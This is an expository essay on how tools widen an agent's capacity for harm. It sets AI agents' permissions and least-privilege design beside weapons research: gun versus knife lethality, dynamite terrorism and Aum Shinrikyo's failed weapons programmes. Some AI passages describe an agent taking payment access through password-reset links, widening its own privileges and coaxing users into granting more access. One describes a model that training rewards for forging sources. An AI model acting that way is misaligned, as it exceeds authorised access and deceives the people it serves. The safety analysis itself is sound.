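# How tool use expands an agent's capacity to cause harm

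## What a tool adds to an agent

An agent is a person, group or program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A tool is anything outside the agent that it can use to perceive, calculate or act, such as a telescope, a pocket calculator, a rifle or a bank login. How much harm an agent can do depends on its tools as well as its aims and intelligence. If two equally intelligent burglars want to rob a bank, the one who has the code to the vault is the greater threat.

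Criminologists, arms-control negotiators and computer-security engineers studied the link between tools and harm long before it applied to artificial intelligence. It began to apply when developers connected language models, which are programs trained to continue a piece of text, to software that lets them search the web, send messages, run code and spend money. An AI agent is a language model that can call such tools and act over many steps. Tools let it carry out bad advice that it could otherwise only give to someone.

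### An office assistant and its tools

Suppose a firm with 10,000 customers installs an assistant built on a language model. At first the assistant has no tools and can only write answers to questions that employees type. Later the firm connects it to the customer records, then to email, and finally to the company's payment account. The model stays the same, but its action space, the set of actions it can take, grows with each connection. Stein (2026) writes in *How are AI agents used?*, a study of about 177,000 agent tools, that "tools define an AI agent's action space."

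The firm can connect a tool to the assistant and still limit what the assistant does with it. A permission is what a system allows an agent to do with a tool, so the assistant may have permission to read customer records but not to change them. A credential is a password, key or token that shows a system that its holder has certain permissions. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, through a web browser if the user also supplies a login, or through a tool that runs code if the user also supplies an access token. A credential may therefore greatly increase what an agent can reach through a general tool such as a browser.

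Many AI risk frameworks use the term "affordances" for the opportunities to act that an agent's surroundings give it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes affordances from permissions, because an agent can have either without the other. For example, an AI system may have the technical means to open a social media site but lack permission to post there, or have permission to post but no connection to the site.

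The system can also permit actions the user did not mean to allow. An employee who asks the assistant to correct one phone number has authorised only that correction, even if the assistant's credential would let it delete the whole table. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) bases its account of harm on this gap. Harmful text, such as a libel, is harmful whoever asked for it. A command to delete user 7731 is unobjectionable as text, so reading it cannot show whether it does harm. That depends on whether the command uses more authority than the user granted.

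Two more terms, capability and propensity, describe the agent itself. Capability is what an agent is skilled enough to do if it has the means. Stix and colleagues measure it under favourable conditions, with good prompting and enough resources. Propensity is how likely the agent is to take a harmful action that is open to it. Connecting the agent to the firm's database doesn't by itself change either one, so identical models may have different risk profiles, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They add that a text-only system still has some influence through the people who act on what it writes, so the office assistant had a small action space even at the start.

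### How a language model calls a tool

A language model produces only text. To let it act, a developer gives it a written description of each available function's name, purpose and inputs. When a task calls for a tool, the model writes a structured request, such as the function name "send_email" with an address, a subject and a message. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. The model then writes another request or a final answer. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own".

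That division of labour allows for safeguards. The software can hold the credential so that the model never sees it, and can refuse a request or show it to a person first. Whoever builds the software decides whether to include these safeguards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024, is now the dominant way of connecting AI agents to tools. Its specification recommends that a human should always be able to deny a tool call, but does not mandate any particular way of asking.

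Early systems had short lists of actions. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only browser. The model could write commands to search, follow a link, find or quote a passage, scroll, go back and stop, and the browser ignored anything else. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a model alternate between writing a thought, taking an action and observing the result. On Wikipedia, the model could only search for a page, look up a phrase on it or finish with an answer. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) taught a model to place tool calls in the middle of its own sentences. The model inserted possible calls into ordinary text, software ran them, and the researchers trained the model on the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict.

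Toolformer's five tools were a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search, a calculator, a translator and a calendar. They could only look up or compute information, and the model could not feed one tool's output into another. Today's agents chain tools together and use them to change things in the outside world.

The developers of these early systems already limited the available actions for safety. Nakano and colleagues noted that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, so their browser allowed the model only to search and follow existing links. Yao and colleagues likewise prevented their agent from editing Wikipedia, and they used a simulated shopping site where it could not make real purchases.

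### The worst case cannot shrink

The reasoning behind such restrictions starts with an agent's action space, A. A plan is any course of action the agent can put together from A, and each plan p does some amount of harm H(p). Let M(A) be the largest H(p) of any plan, which is the worst harm the agent can do with A.

Now add a tool, so that the action space grows from A to A′ and A′ contains everything in A. Every old plan is still available, because the agent can simply leave the new tool alone. The largest value in a list cannot fall when the list gets longer. Therefore:

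M(A′) ≥ M(A)

The sign allows equality. A spell-checker probably adds nothing to the worst the office assistant can do.

The inequality also implies that taking a tool away never makes the worst case worse. This is the simplest justification for least privilege, the rule that a program or user should have only the permissions its task needs. Stix and colleagues recommend least privilege for AI systems, but they concede that an agent with fewer tools is less useful and that competition pushes firms to give agents more tools.

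Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a formal counterpart. Spera starts with the set of things a system can do and a set of rules, each of which adds a new capability once the system has all the capabilities the rule requires. Applying the rules until they add nothing new gives the closure of the set, which is everything the system can eventually reach. Adding to the starting set never removes anything from its closure. So if a set of tools is safe, meaning its closure contains nothing on a list of forbidden outcomes, every subset of it is safe too.

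The argument assumes that nothing else changes when the agent gains a tool. If the firm connects the assistant to email and on the same day installs a filter that blocks outgoing customer data, the worst-case harm may well fall, but because of the filter. If the firm replaces full database access with a form that shows one record a day, the inequality does not apply, because the new action space does not contain the old one.

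### Tools that add more together than apart

The inequality gives a direction but no size, and the size depends on what the agent already holds. Count harm, for the moment, as the number of customer records that leave the firm, and suppose that only employees entitled to see the records read the assistant's answers. An assistant that can read all 10,000 records but has no way to send them out leaks nothing. An assistant that can send email but has never seen a record leaks nothing either. Give it both and the worst case is 10,000:

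M(read) = 0, M(email) = 0, M(read and email) = 10,000

So the danger of email access depends on what else the assistant can do. By this measure, it adds zero to an assistant with no other tools and 10,000 to one that can already read the records.

Spera proves the general version with an equally small example, in which two ingredients are harmless separately but a rule unlocks a forbidden outcome when both are present. Merging two safe sets of tools can therefore produce an unsafe set. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security engineers have known for decades about attackers who combine privileges. The paper contributes the application to AI agents and some evidence that joint requirements are common. Of 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. Those were everyday tasks, so the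 figure doesn't estimate how often combining tools is dangerous.

Approving tools one at a time can miss risks that arise when an agent combines them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes a scheme that counts read-only tools as low risk. Tools that send, delete, share, pay or update count as medium or high risk and stay hidden from the agent until certain conditions hold. This works for the office assistant because the scheme would guard the email step of the leak. It works less well in a case from *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), where an agent consults a bank-statement reader, a calendar, a contacts manager and a search-history reader. All four tools only read data, but together they let the agent infer something private about the user that none of them reveals alone. The inference comes out during an ordinary task, with no attacker involved. Intelligence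 agencies call this problem the mosaic effect, in which pieces of unclassified information can together reveal a secret.

One remedy is to check the whole sequence of calls as well as each call. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) adds a check on the chain that allows only what the policies of all its tools permit. If the policy on customer records requires data to stay inside the firm, the assistant can't put anything it reads there into an outside email, even if the email policy freely allows outside mail. Someone still has to write policies that anticipate the dangerous combinations, because calculation can't supply a rule that nobody thought of. According to Spera's analysis, once the rules are written, a computer can quickly check whether a given set of tools reaches a forbidden outcome, but finding the minimal dangerous combinations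 is much harder in general.

### Worst-case harm and expected harm

M(A) describes what could happen. It does not say how likely that is, and a firm deciding whether to connect a tool will want to know both. Expected harm weighs each plan by the probability that the agent carries it out:

E(A) = sum over all plans p of (probability of p, given A) × H(p)

The probability that an agent causes harm through a given plan depends on both its propensity to choose the plan and its skill in carrying it out. An agent may never choose the most harmful plan available, or may choose it and fail. A new tool can also change the probabilities of all the plans the agent already had, so expected harm can fall even as the range of possible actions grows.

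A safeguard that an agent controls protects against the agent's mistakes but not against its bad intentions. Suppose the assistant has permission to change 10,000 records, and each year there is a 1% chance that it deletes them all by mistake. The expected loss is 100 records a year. If the assistant also has a backup tool, which it uses every night and which fails to restore the data one time in twenty, the expected loss drops to five. The worst case is still 10,000, because the assistant could skip the backup and then delete everything. If the firm instead keeps the backups on a machine the assistant cannot access, the worst case drops as well.

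Schick and colleagues measured what a calculator adds by running the same model on three sets of arithmetic word problems, with tool calls switched on and then off. The model scored 40.4, 29.4 and 44.0 with calls, and 14.8, 6.3 and 15.0 without them. It was small even for 2023, and current models do far better unaided, but the comparison isolates the tool's effect well. A calculator would reduce the accidental damage done by an assistant that works out refunds.

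Looking facts up also helps, but it can replace one kind of error with another. Yao and colleagues examined samples of right and wrong answers to questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model worked from memory and none when it could consult Wikipedia. But faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of the failures with Wikipedia and 16% without, often because the model got stuck repeating itself. Overall accuracy on that test was slightly lower with Wikipedia (27.4% against 29.4%).

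Action tools, which change something outside the agent, make the agent's remaining errors more harmful. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "action amplification", in which a small misreading that would once have produced a wrong sentence now alters data, changes permissions or starts a process that nobody can reverse. If an assistant that can only produce text misunderstands "close the Miller account", an employee reads a mistaken reply, but an assistant with write access to the database could delete the Millers' records without any ill intent.

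An agent's tools can also affect its propensity to cause harm. Nakano and colleagues remarked that even if no human demonstrator ever forged a Wikipedia source, a model that happened to do so during trial-and-error training would probably be rewarded and learn to repeat it. The model could not have formed this habit if the action had been unavailable during training.

Sienicki and Sienicki do not assume that more capability or more access always means more danger. They are right about expected harm, and their position is consistent with the inequality, which concerns only the worst case. Which deserves more weight depends on how much anyone knows about the agent. Expected harm is a fair guide for a bookkeeper who has been trusted for twenty years, but planning for the worst case is safer when nobody has measured an agent's propensities or when a stranger might be able to steer it.

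### Tools an agent obtains for itself

Agents can also find, steal, buy, build or ask for tools beyond those the firm initially gives them. When they do, the firm's list of tools understates the action space. For example, many online services send password-reset links by email, so an assistant that can read the company inbox and open links may be able to reset the payment service's password and log in, even though the firm never gave it a payment tool. The worst-case calculation therefore has to include whatever the agent can acquire using what it already has.

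Stix and colleagues single out the ability to create cloud accounts and manage credentials because a system could use it to give itself computing resources or widen its own privileges. They also expect that more advanced systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant extra access. Nakano and colleagues thought in 2021 that their model was far too weak to escape its short list of commands, but they argued that the burden of proof for giving a model web access should rise with the model's capabilities.

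Building tools has become easier, so a missing tool is less of an obstacle than it was. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of the MCP servers (small programs that offer tools to agents) published in January 2025 and in 62% of those published in February 2026. Most of this assistance presumably went to people programming with an AI agent, so the increase is poor evidence that agents are building tools for themselves.

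### Five ways a tool can enlarge harm

A tool can make greater harm possible in five ways, and an investigator can ask about each in any case, from a stabbing to a data breach.

The first thing a tool adds is reach, which is access to something the agent could not access before. The assistant could not use the payment account until the firm connected it. Judging how much reach a tool adds requires knowing what the agent could already access by other means, because a tool that duplicates existing access adds little.

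Speed matters because it can leave other people too little time to step in. An employee who copies out the customer list by hand needs days, and a colleague may well notice, while the assistant needs only minutes. The effect of a gain in speed depends on how the time the harm takes compares with the time others need to detect and stop it, so a tenfold gain may change nothing or may remove the only chance to intervene.

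The number of targets often rises with speed, but the two are separate. Writing a fraudulent message to all 10,000 customers takes the assistant nearly the same effort as writing to one. A slow tool can also reach many targets. A forged notice in the firm's monthly mailing takes weeks to arrive but still reaches every customer.

Irreversibility is about whether harm can be undone. A deleted record may be restored from a backup, but a leak can't be undone once a stranger has read the record. Payment tools can also differ sharply in this respect. A bank can sometimes recall a transfer, whereas Stein warns that agents with tools for moving cryptocurrency can do immediate and irreversible damage.

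Finally, a tool can supply skill that its user lacks. Stein mentions programs that guess passwords automatically, which could lower the barriers to crime if many people adopted them. Such a program is a convenience for an expert, but it lets a novice do something they couldn't do before. The added harm then depends on how many people already had the motive and lacked only the training.

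## Guns and knives: the same attack with different weapons

Criminologists have argued since the 1950s about whether guns make attacks deadlier, or whether people who already mean to kill are more likely to use them. Marvin Wolfgang, who studied homicides in Philadelphia, took the second view in *Patterns in Criminal Homicide* (1958). He expected that taking guns away would prevent few killings, because "the offender would select some other weapon to achieve the same destructive goal." Criminologists call this the substitution hypothesis. Wolfgang offered it as an opinion and explained that testing it would require finding out how many shootings would have been stabbings or beatings if no gun had been available.

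Evidence that gun violence rises with access to guns doesn't show whether total violence also rises, as *Firearms Homicides and Gun Control Effectiveness* (1972) pointed out. If every shooting in a city became an equally deadly stabbing, gun deaths would fall to zero, but the same number of people would die.

### Guns and knives in Chicago

In *Is Gun Control Likely To Reduce Violent Killings?* (1968), Franklin Zimring, a law professor at the University of Chicago, tested Wolfgang's claim against police records. He conceded that a gangland assassin who could not get a gun would use something like dynamite instead. He wanted to know how many killers were like that assassin.

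In Chicago in 1967, 82% of homicides grew out of quarrels over domestic matters, money, drink and the like, and in 54% the attacker, the victim or both had been drinking. Of the people who died in shootings, 70% had a single wound, although most guns hold several rounds. Zimring inferred that many attackers have no settled intention to kill, but want to win a fight and stop once the other person is down, whether or not the wound will be fatal. With such attackers, whether a fight becomes a homicide can depend on the weapon. Zimring later called this effect of the weapon, as distinct from the attacker's intent, "instrumentality".

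He then compared guns with knives, the likeliest substitute. The Chicago police recorded these attacks from 1965 to 1967:

| Weapon | Non-fatal attacks | Deaths | Share of attacks that killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | 16,127 | 391 | 2.4% |
| Gun | 5,583 | 777 | 12.2% |

Gun attacks killed about five times as often as knife attacks. Reporting habits probably make this gap look smaller than it is. Police officers regarded shootings as more dangerous than stabbings, and victims probably did too, so the records are likely to miss more minor knife attacks than minor gun attacks. Counting the missing knife attacks would lower the death rate for knives.

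The possibility that knife attackers intend less harm is harder to rule out. Zimring calculated that more than three-quarters of knife attacks would have to be half-hearted to explain the whole gap in death rates, even if every gun attack was in earnest. To test this, he examined four weeks of records from late 1967, covering 366 knife attacks and 247 gun attacks. He used the location of the worst wound as a sign of what the attacker had aimed for. Knife attackers struck the head, neck, torso or shoulders in 70% of cases, compared with 56% for gun attackers. They were also much more likely to wound the victim more than once.

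Wound location is a better clue to intent with a knife than with a gun, since a shooter who aims at the chest may hit a leg or miss. Zimring therefore repeated the comparison using assumptions that worked against his conclusion. He counted every gun attack as serious, including the misses, but counted a knife attack only if the blade had punctured a vital area. The gun attacks were still two and a half times as likely to kill as the knife attacks.

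He would not predict from his ratio that four-fifths of gun killings would disappear along with the guns, because some killers really were determined and he had no way to count them. He said only that the effect looked "quite substantial".

Recent hospital figures show an even wider gap. *Hospital Costs and Fatality Rates of Traumatic Assaults by Mechanism* (Barry, Crealey and colleagues, 2022) found that 15.3% of firearm assaults treated in American hospitals from 2016 to 2018 ended in death, against 1.05% of assaults with sharp objects. These rates do not account for the attackers' intent, and many of the knife wounds were presumably minor, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole difference to the weapon.

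### Guns of different calibres

Comparing shootings with other shootings reduces the problem of intent, because all the attackers chose a gun. Their guns still differ in calibre, roughly the diameter of the bullet. Zimring used this approach in *The Medium Is the Message* (1972) to study Chicago attacks from 1970. He estimated that deaths would have been 62% higher if every attacker had used a .38 calibre gun and 48% lower if all had used a .22. Koper reports these estimates in *Gun Density Versus Gun Type* (1997), but warns that Zimring could control only crudely for other differences between the attackers, the victims and the situations.

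Braga and Cook (2018), in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury*, repeated the analysis with better records. They used Boston police files from 2010 to 2014 to compare 220 people who died of gunshot wounds with a random sample of 291 who survived. The police had established the calibre in 367 cases. Compared with small calibres (.22, .25 and .32), medium calibres such as 9 mm had 2.3 times the odds of death, and large ones such as .45 had 4.5 times the odds.

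Multiplying the odds of death by 4.5 raises the probability of death by a smaller factor. If 10% of people shot with a small gun die, the odds of death are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 4.5 gives 4.5 to 9, or a one-in-three chance of dying, which is a little more than three times the original probability. *Guns Do Kill People* (2018), Braga and Cook's summary for general readers in The Regulatory Review, loosely describes death as nearly five times likelier with a large gun.

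Braga and Cook also simulated what would have happened if every attacker had used a small-calibre gun and nothing else had changed. Gun homicides fell by 39.5% in the simulation. The real reduction may well be larger, because their sample included nearly every homicide but fewer than a third of the survivors. About half the people in the sample had died, compared with fewer than one in five of everyone shot. When death is that common, the same change in odds produces a smaller proportional change in deaths.

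Braga and Cook could not tell from the files what the shooters intended, so they looked for signs that people with larger-calibre guns were more determined or more skilled, such as more shots fired, more wounds or wounds to the head. They found no statistically significant link between calibre and any of these signs, as one would expect if the guns had been handed out at random. This is good evidence that calibre was unrelated to determination or skill, though a few hundred cases are too few to rule out a moderate link.

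Their broader conclusion, that chance rather than intent largely decides who survives a shooting, is harder to accept. Among the cases with known calibre, 65% of those who died had several wounds, compared with 27% of survivors. Some of that difference may be due to luck or good aim, but some is probably due to attackers who kept firing because they wanted the victim dead.

NRA-ILA (2018), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, mocked the study's "shocking conclusion" that larger bullets are deadlier. If that finding is obvious, it is also obvious that a weapon can change the outcome of an attack even if the attacker's intent stays the same.

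A large effect on each shooting can still be hard to see in a city's homicide rate. Koper studied Dallas from 1980 to 1992, when large-calibre guns rose from about 45% to about 60% of the handguns that police confiscated. Each one-percentage-point increase was associated with roughly one more gun homicide per quarter, but changes in weaponry explained only a modest part of the variation in gun homicides. Koper concluded that the trend was mainly due to other factors.

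Semi-automatic pistols fire somewhat faster than revolvers and often hold more rounds. Their share of confiscated handguns rose from about 25% to 65% over the same period, with no clear effect on gun homicides, probably because most criminal gun attacks involve three shots or fewer, which a revolver can fire just as well. Faster fire could matter a great deal, however, when someone shoots into a crowd.

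### What the attackers intended

Gun-policy experts still disagree sharply about how many prevented gun homicides would happen anyway by other means. In a RAND Corporation survey that Braga and Cook cite, the median estimate was 20% among specialists who favoured stricter gun laws and 90% among those who favoured looser ones.

At Zimring's Chicago death rates, 1,000 gun attacks kill 122 people. If all 1,000 attackers switch to knives and try no harder to kill than other knife attackers, 24 people die, about 20% as many. For the knife attacks to kill 90% as many, nearly all of the 122 killers would have to be determined enough to kill with whatever weapon they could find. That is hard to reconcile with the drunken quarrels and single wounds in the Chicago files.

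The calculation assumes that people who use guns are otherwise like people who use knives, which may not be true. Koper reviewed James Wright and Peter Rossi's survey of prisoners in ten American states, which gave some evidence that serious offenders own larger handguns than the general public does. Among the prisoners, however, those who wanted a large calibre were hardly more likely than the rest to say that they had acquired their latest handgun for crime (a correlation of 0.12). Koper thinks criminals mostly carry what is in circulation and affordable.

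Wells, in *The Situational Role of Firearms in Violent Encounters*, tried to measure intent directly by using interviews in which male prisoners described violent or nearly violent incidents and said whether they had meant to injure the other person. With intent held constant, having a gun made a man more likely to attack. Gun attacks were less likely than other attacks to injure the target, but the injuries they did cause were more likely to be severe. The lower injury rate agrees with Zimring's records, in which 12% of gun attackers missed and only one knife attacker in the four weeks failed to wound. The method's weakness is its reliance on prisoners' memories and their honesty about their motives.

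In *Examining the effects of firearm lethality and aggressors' intentions to kill*, Klein, Schnell and colleagues (2025) studied 329 shootings at American schools from 1990 to 2016. They classified each shooter's intent from recorded actions, such as whether the shooter had planned the attack and whether someone had provoked it. Klein reports in *Beyond Intent*, a summary of the study, that shootings by people who had planned to kill without provocation were 18% more likely to end in a death, and that more powerful guns raised the probability of death by about 22% after the researchers accounted for intent. The probability rose from about 39% with weaker intent and a low-powered gun to 77% with stronger intent and a high-powered one.

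Klein also reports that 80% of the shooters got their guns from family, friends or informal markets. This suggests that many used whatever gun they could get, which supports treating the gun's power as partly a matter of chance. The measure of intent may be biased, because investigators probably document fatal shootings more thoroughly than non-fatal ones and so find more signs of planning. That would tend to exaggerate the role of intent.

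Together, the studies make it very unlikely that intent explains the whole difference between weapons, but they do not establish how many lives the absence of guns would save. Comparisons between calibres include only gun attacks, and police files do not record attacks that never happened because the would-be attacker had only a knife. Zimring acknowledged this gap in 1968. Guns work at a distance, so they make some attacks possible that knives do not. But most Chicago killings happened indoors between people who knew each other, and Zimring thought range mattered in comparatively few of them. Killings of police officers were an exception, and Wolfgang too had thought that the absence of guns might prevent some of those deaths.

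### Two school attacks on the same day

On 14 December 2012, a man with a knife attacked a primary school in Chenpeng, a village in central China, and wounded 23 children and an elderly woman. Later that day, a man with a semi-automatic rifle entered Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, where he killed 20 children and six members of staff and wounded two other adults. The attackers injured or killed similar numbers of people at the two schools, 24 in Chenpeng and 28 at Sandy Hook, but 26 of the victims at Sandy Hook died and everyone wounded in Chenpeng survived.

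The comparison illustrates instrumentality vividly but is poor evidence for it, because nobody can establish that the two men were equally determined to kill. The Sandy Hook gunman fired more than 150 rounds and shot many of his victims several times, so he had a powerful weapon and, apparently, a very strong intention to use it. People also remember this pair because the contrast is stark. In March 2010 a man with a knife killed eight children outside a primary school in Nanping, also in China, and a comparison using that attack would show a smaller gap.

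Larger collections of cases don't rely on one striking pair, but they can have their own selection problems. *Firearm Type and Number of People Killed* covers 184 fatal public mass shootings in the United States from 1966 to 2023, so it cannot show how often an attempt with a given weapon kills nobody. The effect of the type of gun is also hard to isolate. Attackers who had an assault weapon, broadly a military-style semi-automatic firearm, brought more than one gun in 82% of cases, against 40% for other attackers. A higher death toll could come from the assault weapon, the additional guns or more careful preparation.

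### Whether seeing a weapon makes people aggressive

Instrumentality concerns what happens once someone attacks. Psychologists have separately claimed that merely seeing a weapon makes people more aggressive, which is known as the weapons effect. If this is true, a weapon would increase both its user's propensity to do harm and the harm an attack can do.

Leonard Berkowitz and Anthony LePage reported the effect in *Weapons as Aggression-Eliciting Stimuli* (1967). In their experiment, 100 male students at the University of Wisconsin each received either one or seven mild electric shocks from a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. Each student could then give shocks in return. Students who had received seven shocks gave back about six when two guns lay on the table, and fewer than five when the table was empty or held badminton rackets. The guns made no clear difference to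 students who had received only one shock.

Other researchers struggled to reproduce the result. Arnold Buss and colleagues failed to find it in several experiments in the early 1970s, and Monte Page and Rick Scheidt suspected that some students had guessed what the experimenters expected and played along. Benjamin, Kepes and Bushman (2018) later combined 78 studies with 7,668 participants. On average, weapons increased aggressive thoughts and behaviour, but not feelings of anger. Some of these averages did not hold up after the researchers adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive findings.

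The evidence for the weapons effect is therefore much weaker than the evidence that guns make attacks deadlier, and guns could make attacks deadlier even if the weapons effect were not real. Wells's finding that men with guns were more likely to attack has a simpler explanation than the weapons effect, which is that holding a gun gives a man a better chance of winning a fight. A student looking at a gun on a table has no such advantage.

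## Dynamite and sarin: what small groups could do with new weapons

A gun makes one attacker deadlier, but people who want to overthrow a government or terrorise a city have often looked for something stronger. In the late nineteenth century, many of them turned to dynamite, which quarries and railway builders bought in bulk. A century later, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, spent years and millions of dollars on nerve gas and biological weapons, but killed fewer people with them than a single bomb killed on Wall Street in 1920.

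### Why dynamite spread

Alfred Nobel developed dynamite in the 1860s for blasting rock. It is a main case in *Power to the People* (2019), terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin's book about how attackers adopt new technology. Cronin distinguishes closed technologies, such as nuclear weapons, which states control tightly, from open ones, such as dynamite, which spread widely outside the state, according to *Roundtable XII-14*, a set of scholarly reviews of the book (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021).

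People without an army or a laboratory want a weapon that is accessible, cheap, simple to use, effective, and easy to carry and hide, according to Cronin, whose list Hammes (2020) gives in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*. Dynamite met every condition. Manufacturers opened factories around the world because it was so useful in construction, and bombings followed. Cronin found that the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a plant that made high explosives.

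The pattern fits the idea that supply drives attacks, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Explosives plants presumably stood near industrial regions, where anarchists, strikers and likely targets were also concentrated, so many of the attacks might have happened within 150 miles of a factory whatever weapon was used. Bombing was also older than dynamite, which made it easier and more destructive. Felice Orsini and his accomplices threw home-made bombs at Napoleon III in 1858, and other radicals went on using Orsini's design for decades.

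In 1881 the People's Will, a Russian revolutionary group, used dynamite to assassinate Tsar Alexander II. The Wall Street bomb of 1920, generally attributed to anarchists, killed 30 people and wounded more than 300, an exceptional toll for the time. A bomb that one person could carry could do only fairly limited harm, so the total damage depended mainly on how many people were willing to use one. According to Hammes, successful bombings drew new recruits to anarchism, who then carried out more bombings with better tactics.

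Hammes also reports that regulating explosives reduced bombings in Europe. The United States did not regulate explosives, and bombings there continued until the country dealt with the social grievances behind them. Anarchists and unionists carried out 216 bombings there between 1867 and 1934, or about three a year. The comparison supports controlling explosives, but if easing grievances could end the bombings in America, it may also have contributed to the decline in Europe.

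### Aum Shinrikyo's attacks

Aum Shinrikyo had far greater resources than an anarchist cell. Shoko Asahara founded it as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He came to preach that an apocalypse was near, and eventually that his followers should hasten it. Olson (1999) reports in *Aum Shinrikyo* that one of the cult's leaders put its net worth in March 1995 at about $1.5 billion. It had between 20,000 and 40,000 members worldwide, and its businesses included a computer manufacturer and a chain of restaurants. It also had about two dozen properties in Japan, offices in three other countries and a surplus Soviet military helicopter, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

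The cult recruited scientists and engineers, though most were young and inexperienced. It had a laboratory for toxins by 1990 and later replaced it with two new ones. Its chemical plant, disguised as a shrine, contained first-rate equipment that members had bought on the open market. The cult designed the plant to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year, a nerve agent that German chemists had discovered in the 1930s.

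Most of what outsiders know about the weapons programmes comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his colleagues interviewed senior members of the cult in a Tokyo prison.

Those interviews filled a gap in what was known about the cult's biological weapons, because the Japanese authorities had concentrated on the chemical weapons that caused casualties. Between 1990 and 1995 the cult tried repeatedly to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo. Its targets included the parliament, the Imperial Palace, an airport and two American naval bases. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. One member fell into a tank meant to contain botulinum toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

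The cult did kill people with its chemical weapons. On 27 June 1994 members released sarin in a residential district of Matsumoto, a city northwest of Tokyo, to kill three judges who seemed likely to rule against the cult in a property dispute. The judges survived, but eight of their neighbours died, one of them years later, and about 660 people were injured. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway, all heading for the station that serves the national police headquarters. The cult had learned that the police were planning raids and, in Olson's account, wanted to kill as many police officers as possible.

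*The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* gives the Tokyo police count as 13 deaths and 6,226 reports of injury. Later counts add a fourteenth death. Most of the injuries were mild. *Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014) lists 54 people as severely injured and 980 as moderately affected. The two sarin attacks together killed 21 or 22 people, fewer than the 26 killed by one man with a rifle at Sandy Hook, but they injured far more, and some survivors had lasting symptoms.

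### Why the cult fell so far short

Part of the explanation is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. Danzig said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports his example of Seiichi Endo, the cult's chief biologist, who had trained on viruses and had little skill with bacteria. Money could not easily make up for this lack of skill. Researchers have since tested whether language models can give novices such skill.

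Better laboratory skill would probably not have been enough, because the cult faced several obstacles that were each enough to cause failure. It seems never to have obtained potent biological agents. Bleek argues that even if it had, it would have struggled to grow them, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to them, and crude methods of spreading the material would have made few outsiders ill.

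Problems with production and delivery also held back the chemical programme. An accident in the summer of 1994 shut the sarin plant, which was still idle at the time of the Tokyo attack. The cult tried to recruit Russian weapons engineers who could restart it, but failed. The cult never found a precise way to spread any of its agents, and in Matsumoto a change in the wind carried the gas away from the judges, according to Fox News' *Study*, a report on the Danzig findings.

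Other difficulties came from the way the cult ran itself, according to observations from the study reprinted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011). The leaders did most of the key work themselves to keep it secret, which cut them off from people with the right skills. Power and money went to favourites with poor judgement, some of whom exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Even slight police pressure disrupted the work. When officers arrested three leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult feared a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know about.

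Rosenau (2001) concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that killing large numbers of people with germs may be much harder than many commentators had claimed. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, apparently agreed, and came to believe that American officials exaggerated how effective biological weapons were to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

Danzig and his colleagues are less reassured. They stress that the cult kept going after accidents and failures until something worked, and Danzig compared this to Russian roulette, in which the player survives several empty chambers before reaching a loaded one. As a rule of thumb, they think makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. Aum's record suggests the estimate for biologists is too low, at least for a badly run group, since its five years of work on biological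 weapons produced no known casualties.

Aum's failure is less reassuring if its incompetence was an accident than if violent groups like it tend to be incompetent. Bleek blames the cult's bungling about as much as the difficulty of the task, so a better-run group might do more harm. But Rosenau points out that a paranoid, fantasy-prone and violent organisation is a poor place for careful science. If the beliefs that make people want mass death also tend to make them bad at laboratory work, groups with both the motive and the skill will be rarer than we would expect from the numbers of violent groups and trained scientists.

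### Whether lethal power is getting cheaper

Several writers have argued that technology is steadily reducing the number of people needed to kill on a large scale. The British astronomer Martin Rees brought the idea to a wide audience in *Our Final Century* (2003). In *Strategic Terrorism* (2013), Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argues for it using the history of weapons. He observes that for most of history, deadlier weapons needed larger industries. A steel sword took more equipment to make than a bronze one, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak and cost more than $26 billion in 2013 dollars.

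Myhrvold argues that the high cost of the deadliest weapons made the world safer, because few organisations could build them, and those that could were states, whose leaders knew that an enemy would strike back. He says the cost has fallen by many orders of magnitude in a single generation, mainly because of biotechnology and the spread of nuclear materials. A stateless group has no territory to threaten, so it may use a weapon that a government would only keep in reserve.

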